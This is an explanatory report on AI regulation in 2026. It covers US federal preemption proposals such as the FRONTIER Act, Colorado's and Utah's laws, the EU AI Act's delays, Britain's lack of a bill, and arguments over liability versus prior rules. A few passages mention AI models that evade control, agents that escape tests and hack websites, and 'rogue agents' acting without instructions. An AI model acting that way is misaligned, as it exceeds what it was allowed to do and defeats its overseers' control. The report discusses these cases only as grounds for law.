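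On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's reading of the law, which courts need not accept. No court had settled the matter by the end of November. Colorado had replaced its act with a milder one in May, before judges ruled on lawsuits against the original act by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

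### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more serious proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it would impose federal duties on developers in exchange for preempting state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

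Under the bipartisan draft, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this would block California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. Insurance Journal (2026) adds that states could not require developers to test models before release. In a question-and-answer document, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the draft as a single standard with several enforcers, because state attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules.

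Development and use are hard to separate. If a state forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm, the law governs the product's use, but the developer may have to retrain the model to comply and could argue in court that the state is regulating development. A letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states predicted that technology companies would use the clause this way. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 of the signatories were Democrats, 98 were Republicans and one was an independent. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling.

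The committee system in Congress also hindered the draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could have claimed a role in it. Its sponsors therefore split most of it into 11 smaller bills. None had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

### The FRONTIER Act

The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. It applies to general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 500 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about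 33 trillion tokens.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three levels of duties, and each level includes the duties of the levels below it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use of models |
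| Very large frontier | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier that assesses its safeguards and reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the licensed verifier must judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are adequate. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, harmful conduct without human oversight, or a model that evades control. Safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh this risk, given the probability and size of each.

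That standard may permit large risks. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes on a simple reading of the standard. The verifier would also need a credible estimate of the probability, because at 5 per cent the expected damage would be $250 billion and the model would fail.

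Violations of the reporting and auditing rules would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model, or its use, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewals would require new findings. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by other means. Companies would have a published procedure to rely on, which they lacked when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June. One weakness is that the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms tend to reduce the computing power needed for a given ability.

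Section 9(b) would preempt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own governments' use of AI, and pass laws that do not single out AI developers. The bill does not define "new", but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets, so the sponsors evidently meant to include laws passed before the bill.

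Section 9 also defines a developer much more broadly than the rest of the bill does, with no computing threshold. A state might therefore be unable to require an outside audit of a small model that specialises in dangerous biology, even though the bill would not require one. Americans for Responsible Innovation also worries that courts might apply the clause to state laws that protect patients and consumers. The group objects that preemption would never expire and would start at once, while the system of licensed verifiers would take years to set up.

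On 19 November Trahan released a new outline that would make Section 9(b) a floor, so that state laws more protective than the bill would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, and that Trahan might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

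### One state law under each proposal

A hypothetical state law illustrates the effect of these proposals. It requires very large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every three months. They must also test each new model themselves for the ability to help build biological weapons, but they don't have to publish the results. The law also requires hospitals to tell patients when AI contributes to a diagnosis.

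| Proposal | Audit every three months | Developer's own weapons test | Notice to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Executive order and FTC statement | Survives unless a court overturns it | Survives unless a court overturns it | Survives unless a court overturns it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Blocked for three years | Blocked for three years | Survives |
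| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Blocked | Unclear | Survives |
| FRONTIER Act with a floor, November 2026 | Survives | Probably survives | Survives |

It is unclear how the July bill would treat the weapons test, because the test involves no disclosure, outside auditor or incident report. However, the clause that preserves state rules on the use of AI excludes duties on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A company could cite those words to argue that Congress wanted to keep states out of testing altogether.

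Courts would also have to resolve disputes over a floor. If the state required audits every three months but exempted half the companies that the federal law covers, its law would be stricter for some developers and weaker overall. The published outline does not settle who would decide whether such a law is "more protective". Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes another approach, in a draft that Senator Blackburn released in March 2026. The draft would preempt state law only where it conflicts with the federal act, so all three duties would probably survive as long as companies could obey both laws.

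### Utah and the divisions within both parties

The dispute is not simply between Republicans and Democrats. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google, introduced HB 286 in the 2026 session. The bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the FRONTIER Act and put the heaviest duties on developers that earn at least $500 million a year. These developers would have had to publish safety plans, and those with popular chatbots would also have needed plans to protect children. Companies would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued them.

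The bill cleared a House committee without opposition. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it called "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The sequence suggests that the letter mattered, although many state bills die after a successful committee vote. In June Fiefia won 69.5 per cent of the vote in a primary against a sitting Republican senator. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not end his career, although many issues affect a primary. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

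Supporters of preemption cannot count on either party's votes in Congress. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, while a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the June draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes one group of Democrats that favours compromise with Republicans and another that wants sweeping regulation.

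### The midterms and public opinion

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate from January. This makes it much harder to pass a ceiling that most Democrats oppose, but Democrats still cannot pass a strict federal law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if all members vote.

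The states may change more. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Democrats also won attorney general posts in five states, including Texas and Ohio. More state laws would strengthen the industry's complaint about a patchwork, but would also give more states laws of their own to defend. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

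The American public favours AI regulation in general. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65 per cent of Americans, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

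Lawmakers can learn little about preemption from these figures. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity prices and land use. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. People can also want more regulation without caring whether it comes from Washington or a state capital. At the panel that Keith covered on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect it to.

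### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act largely settled whether member states may set stricter rules than the EU does. The Act aims to create a single market, so they generally may not add their own restrictions on matters it covers. One exception lets them protect workers more strongly when employers use AI. The dispute in Brussels has instead been about when the Act's duties should begin and how heavy they should be.

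The duties on most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, lending and education, were due to take effect in August 2026. European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline to publish technical instructions for meeting these duties. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November 2025 it proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

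The resulting law took effect in July 2026, days before the original deadline. It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved them from August 2027 to August 2028. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

The case for delay was partly practical. The first harmonised standard under the Act appeared only in October 2026, so companies would have had to comply for two months without one. Business groups and some governments also wanted lighter duties. They often cited Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, who warned in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that EU technology rules held back innovation. More than 100 civil society groups opposed the Omnibus, fearing it would weaken protections people had already won. The delay rewards companies that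 did not prepare, and it hurts anyone whom a faulty system rejects for a job or a loan before December 2027.

The same law tightened some rules. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Public anger had grown in January 2026, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. The ban became law about seven months later, far less time than the EU took to write the original Act. Agreement was easier than on the more general risks of hiring or lending software because the harm was visible and the victims were identifiable.

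### Why Britain still has no AI bill

In 2023, the UK's Conservative government decided against an AI statute and asked existing regulators to apply five principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own sectors. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After winning, Labour repeated the aim in the King's Speech but did not name a bill.

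Ministers then postponed the legislation several times. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the delays were partly to align with the Trump administration and avoid making Britain less attractive to AI companies. A dispute over whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission caused further delay. The House of Lords held up a separate data bill over the issue for months, and ministers then talked of a broader AI bill that would also cover copyright. In September 2026 an official update on AI policy listed no bill for frontier models. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

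The UK relies on sector regulators, which has some advantages. A financial regulator already understands banks and has powers over them, and it can issue guidance without waiting for Parliament. It has much less power over a general-purpose model before a bank uses it. The government's AI Security Institute does test such models, but it depends on developers for access. The British approach is therefore weaker when the danger comes more from the model itself than from one use of it.

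### Shared causes and differences

The speed of AI development makes it hard to write rules anywhere. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. In the United States, both sides of the dispute over state laws argue from the pace of change. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued at the same event as Jung that a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time.

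Fear of losing investment also influences all three governments. Trump defends preemption as a way to protect growth, European companies asked for a delay so they could compete, and British ministers worried about deterring American developers. These examples show that the fear affects policy, but not that regulation would drive investment away.

Divided jurisdiction explains much less of the delay in Britain than in the United States. Congress has to settle what states may do, several of its committees claim authority over AI, and new laws need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority. In the EU, the Commission shares enforcement with national authorities, some of which were not ready in time. A British government with a large majority in the House of Commons faces far fewer obstacles. Britain's sector regulators divide responsibility for AI, but Parliament could change that with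 one law. The lack of a British AI bill is therefore better evidence that ministers are reluctant to act than that the system prevents them from acting.

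## The case for little new regulation

People who oppose most new AI rules think existing laws, lawsuits and competition restrain companies better than duties written in advance. The Trump administration holds a version of this view, as do many technology investors, trade groups such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), and defenders of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Their positions differ in places; CCIA wants one national standard rather than none. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, objects to rules that are "not calibrated for risk".

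### Jay Clayton's task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. He has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. The task force must also review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and suggest better responses under agencies' existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

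Clayton has said that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, and he rejects a pause in development (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). On 17 October, he said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he was also considering mandatory incident reports, partly because Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. This would be a new rule, though a modest one. Clayton may also let the industry set up a body to write its own safety standards, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

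The Justice Department is using existing law in a similar way. On 3 December it issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. The guidance emphasises limits on what AI systems may do without approval, continuous monitoring and independent testing, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The guidance creates no new crime but gives companies a reason to take these precautions.

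Clayton compares his approach to early aviation, where the government promoted flying and safety together, and to his work at the SEC. Both comparisons partly support his opponents, because in each case the government did much more than wait for lawsuits. From 1926, federal law required commercial pilots and aircraft to hold government certificates, and companies must generally register securities with the SEC before selling them to the public.

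### Five arguments against new rules

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Nobody can predict how people will use AI or which risks will prove serious; laws are hard to repeal | Early rules would fix mistaken guesses in law |
| Existing law | Laws on fraud, discrimination, negligence and defective products apply to AI; they cover most of the harm it does | Most new AI laws would add cost and little protection |
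| Competition | Rules slow the companies they bind; American rules do not bind Chinese companies | Restraint at home hands the lead to China |
| Incumbency | Many compliance costs are as high for a small company as for a large one | Regulation protects the largest developers from competitors |
| Forgone benefits | AI can save lives and raise incomes; rules delay these benefits | Delay does real harm, which legislators must count |

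An opinion article in the Washington Examiner uses the internet to argue that uncertainty about a new technology is a reason to regulate it lightly. Thirty years ago, no lawmaker foresaw the many small businesses that now sell online, and the article concludes that stricter regulation would have been disastrous. Some early rules for new technologies did become outdated. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and Parliament kept a version of that rule until 1896.

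Waiting to regulate makes sense when useful information will arrive soon and the damage in the meantime is repairable, but less so when an accident could be irreversible or a government needs years to prepare. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build up their ability to act even if they don't yet know which rules they need. A supporter of light regulation could accept this, because hiring experts and developing tests does not commit a government to any particular rule.

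Ordinary harms provide good examples for the argument that existing law already covers AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, without any special law on chatbots. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and vice chair of Clayton's task force, promised on 4 November to publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers. He hoped the list would build public confidence, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a regulation that "could kill the industry" (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*).

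Ramzanali and Lenhart regard this reliance on older laws as regulatory debt, and think the June export controls against Anthropic added to it. Most existing law also responds to harm after it happens, and few laws require developers to test models for dangerous abilities. People who want existing law strictly enforced do not always favor light regulation, either. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout accuses AI companies of trying to escape ordinary law by asking for their own regulator, preemption of state laws and exemptions from rules against collusion.

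Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the argument from competition when Trump signed the order against state AI laws in December 2025. "It is pass/fail versus China," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Clayton thinks that leading also makes AI safer. "Being first will better enable us to address those risks," he said, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). That would be true only if the leader used some of its lead to work on safety. The competition argument also requires that the rules slow American developers enough to matter, which Qian's evidence on Chinese chip shortages makes less likely. Chinese companies are regulated too, and must register many public generative AI services with the government, although those rules deal more with content than with limits on model capability.

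The White House used the incumbency argument to defend the same order, claiming in *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that lower compliance costs will reduce barriers to entry. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, and a company with $10 million spends half.

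Large companies may welcome regulation. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a Malone News newsletter article hostile to the recent calls for AI regulation, gives the example of the American meat inspection law of 1906. The big Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because it helped them sell to Europe. They fought mainly over who would pay for the inspectors. Taxpayers kept paying, and smaller competitors had to meet the federal requirements too. A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that the regulation is good, though the example does not show that inspection was bad for people who ate meat. Legislators can also exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does with its thresholds for revenue and spending.

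Those thresholds may not protect open-weight models released by a large developer. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that open models are safer because many people can inspect them, and that they keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. Small businesses can also build on them without training their own. Some proposed duties are impossible to meet once people have downloaded a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require developers of advanced systems to be able to shut them down (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Supporters of such duties see a reason for caution here, because a developer can't recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

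In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured it. This test can favour either side of the dispute over regulation, because an open model adds little risk if it repeats what is in a library but could add a lot if it makes an attack possible for the first time.

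The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the most extreme version of the argument that regulation delays AI's benefits in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If a medical AI system would save 10,000 lives a year, a safety review that delayed it by six months would lead to 5,000 deaths. A review with a 1 per cent chance of preventing an accident would therefore save lives on average only if the accident would have killed more than 500,000 people. Regulators may neglect deaths caused by delay, because the public blames them for accidents they allowed but seldom notices people who died waiting.

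CCIA also estimates, from its own assumptions, that a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But a rule reduces these benefits only if it delays the products that provide them. A requirement to test the newest general-purpose models would not necessarily delay a hospital system that runs on an older one. Delay also usually postpones a benefit rather than eliminating it, while a catastrophe could cause permanent losses.

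### Liability instead of prior rules

Opponents of rules set in advance often propose liability instead, which makes those who cause harm pay for it. Under negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability for defective products, the victim need only prove that a defect caused the injury. Legislators do not have to predict which precautions will work, because the developer, who knows the most about the model, can choose those that reduce its expected payments at the lowest cost.

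David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, wants to rely on product liability rather than government approval to discipline AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that new European rules on strict liability start on 9 December. These rules, however, will add to the AI Act's duties rather than replace them.

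Some supporters of light regulation also distrust liability. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks differing state liability rules would hurt small developers and that judges lack the necessary expertise. LawAI, a legal research organisation, replies that he underestimates the advantages of liability and the limits of federal regulation. Open-weight developers have a further reason to worry because they cannot monitor how others use their models. If courts made them pay for every misuse, liability could discourage open releases as much as a licensing law would.

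Experts also think American law may not fully cover AI agents that act without instructions (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). For example, the main federal law against hacking generally requires intent, and a developer whose agent escapes from a test may not have intended it to hack anything. Senators from both parties have proposed civil and criminal liability for such cases (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Relying on liability instead of regulation may therefore require new legislation.

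### When the damage is greater than the developer's assets

Even perfect courts can't make a developer pay more than it has. If a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected payment is only $100 million a year. Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem.

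The shortfall weakens the incentive to take care. For example, a precaution that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it would be worth buying for society. But it would reduce the developer's expected payments by only $50 million, so a developer that considers only liability would not buy it. The largest AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion, but they face the same problem if the possible damage exceeds what they are worth.

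Compulsory insurance is one solution. If the law required $100 billion of cover, an insurer would charge at least $1 billion a year. It could offer to charge $500 million less if the developer took the precaution, which would then pay for itself. This works only if the insurer has enough capital to pay a claim and can judge how dangerous the model is, even though no disaster of this kind has happened yet. The government would also have to set the amount of cover and ban uninsured developers from operating, which is itself a rule imposed before any harm occurs.

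American law has required nuclear operators to carry insurance for decades. They must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site, and the industry shares further costs up to a total of about $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress has to decide what to do for the victims. A similar scheme for AI would cover less than a fifth of the damage in the example.

Another solution is punitive damages, which exceed the harm in the case before the court. They are useless after the disaster, when the developer is already bankrupt. Gabriel Weil therefore proposed, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), adding them to smaller cases in which a developer had risked a much larger disaster. If such cases arose in 10 per cent of years, punitive damages of $9 billion each would add $900 million a year to the developer's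 expected payments and close the gap.

But if a near miss caused only $10 million of harm, $9 billion in punitive damages would be 900 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If punitive damages were limited to nine times the compensation, they would add just $9 million a year. Many states also require proof of malice or recklessness. And a disaster may happen without a near miss before it.

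Large penalties would also give companies a reason to hide near misses. The task force evidently sees a similar problem with other penalties. It has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That could produce more reports, but it would weaken one of the penalties meant to substitute for new rules.

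Neither solution works for the worst outcomes. If AI killed a large part of humanity, no payment could compensate for it, and there might be no court to order one. Anyone who thinks such a disaster is likely enough to matter needs something besides liability to prevent it.

### Denying the risk and distrusting the regulator

Some opponents of regulation don't believe in that danger. According to WLRN, Trump used the word "hoax" for the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world. Others take the danger more seriously or consider it someone else's responsibility. Bessent has called warnings of extinction alarmist, but he says AI companies must answer for the risks they create. After some of their leaders asked the government to help slow development, he said that they "can slow down any time they want to" and that the government would not give them a "liability shield" (Pringle (2026),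 in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

Sacks's objection depends on AI being powerful. He predicted in November that Democrats would create a federal AI department whose approval frontier models would need, and that officials would use it to suppress what they considered misinformation. He said the result would be "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence". Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) also describes a bipartisan Senate negotiation over a power to block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court, which would make it harder for officials to abuse the power.

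In Hyperdimensional's *where we are headed part ii*, policy researcher Dean Ball also predicts that AI will become extremely powerful, with computers performing most of the world's intelligent actions, but he hopes that regulation will be modest. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers who volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This would remove some of the liability that Sacks and Clayton rely on.

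Evidence that AI is dangerous might change the minds of people who deny the risk, but it could make people who distrust regulators more opposed to regulation, because a more powerful technology is also more dangerous in the hands of a government. Opponents of this kind are more likely to accept a law that limits what officials can do, with narrow grounds for intervention and a right of appeal to a court.

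Officials can still restrict AI models without such a law. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, and the company says it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation. Sacks defended the administration the next day.

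## The case for regulating how AI is used

Some people who oppose government control over AI models still want new laws on what people do with them. These laws would apply when an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, a bank uses it to score borrowers, police use it to search for a face, or a company offers chatbots to children. The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so supporters would put the legal duties on whoever builds or runs a system for a particular use.

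Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use email fraud as an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a criminal. If developers train models to refuse such requests, they block honest users, and criminals can disguise their purpose. Spam filters and browser warnings work against fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. Laws can also target the fraud itself. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls covers voices cloned with AI, without regulating the models that produce them.

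A system also doesn't have to be advanced to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 ways organisations use software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and make decisions about them. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A law like the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, would cover none of those.

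Discrimination law already covers hiring software, but rejected applicants may not know that software played a part in the decision. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform, sued the company in 2023. Two years later, a federal judge let his age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Few people can afford such a lawsuit, so supporters of regulating how AI is used want companies to check their systems and tell people about them before anyone sues.

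### The EU's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law regulating how AI is used. It classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose, with separate rules for general-purpose models.

| Tier | Examples | What the Act does | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour; inferring workers' emotions | Bans them, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | February 2025 |
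| High-risk systems | Hiring, credit scoring, marking exams | Permits them, with duties before and during use | December 2027, after a delay |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI or seeing synthetic content | August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters, most video games | Imposes almost no duties | – |

Small differences in purpose can change the tier. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on a profile or personality traits, but they may use it to assess the reliability of evidence, which is a high-risk use. A bank's system for scoring borrowers is high-risk, while one that detects financial fraud generally is not. The tiers can also overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also identify itself as a machine.

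Narayanan and Kapoor support regulating uses but criticise sorting them by field. They argue that risk may vary more within a field such as insurance than between fields, because one program decides claims and another only reads scanned forms. The Act partly addresses this by exempting systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people.

### One hiring tool under the Act

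Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks job applications and sells it to a retailer. Under the Act, the software company is the "provider" and the retailer is the "deployer".

The company first has to remove anything the Act prohibits. For example, the tool can't judge from a video whether an applicant is nervous, because the European Commission reads the ban on inferring emotions at work as covering recruitment. The rest of the tool is high-risk because the Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use. The exemption for narrow tasks doesn't apply, because ranking people by their personal data is profiling.

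Before selling the tool, the company must identify and reduce its risks. It must examine the training data for bias, test the tool's accuracy, and design it to keep logs and to let a person understand and override its rankings. It must also write technical documentation and instructions, declare that the tool complies, and register it in an EU database. No outside inspector has to approve a hiring tool, so the company assesses its own compliance unless a regulator investigates. After the sale, the company must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents.

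The retailer must follow the instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. A rejected applicant can ask the retailer to explain what part the tool played and the main reasons for the decision, and can complain to a regulator. If either company breaks these rules, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

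These duties generally do not cover tools that were on the market before December 2027, unless the provider later changes the design significantly. An applicant rejected by an older tool can still rely on EU data-protection law, which since 2018 has restricted important decisions that companies make solely by automated means.

### Colorado replaces prevention with notice

Colorado adopted an AI Act with similar aims in May 2024. It required businesses to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems and gave consumers notices and a chance to appeal. Industry criticism and a federal lawsuit followed, and the state postponed the act from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). In April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while the litigation continued, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.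 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, on 14 May, so the original never took effect.

Colorado's new AI law takes effect in January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, and covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). Businesses must disclose that they use such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain it, let the person correct wrong data, and provide "meaningful human review", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

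Businesses gained the most from the removal of mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, which Holland & Knight's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026) lists among the old act's "most burdensome requirements". The new law also makes allowances for hospitals, insurers and lenders that already follow federal or sector rules, but it still covers important decisions in many fields.

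Supporters of the original act lost most of its requirement to look for discrimination before anyone complains. Suppose the retailer's tool selects 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women for an interview. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, and federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treated anything below four-fifths as evidence of possible discrimination. An annual assessment of all the applicants could reveal this pattern, which a rejected woman cannot see from an explanation of her own score.

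Consumers still gained something from the rewrite. SB 189 voids contract clauses that would make another company pay for a business's own discriminatory use of these tools, so a software company can't pass the cost of its own discrimination on to its customers. The law also had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Its sponsors included state Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had also sponsored the 2024 act. A weaker law that takes effect may protect more people than a stronger one that a court has blocked, though xAI's challenge makes even this uncertain.

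### Connecticut and California

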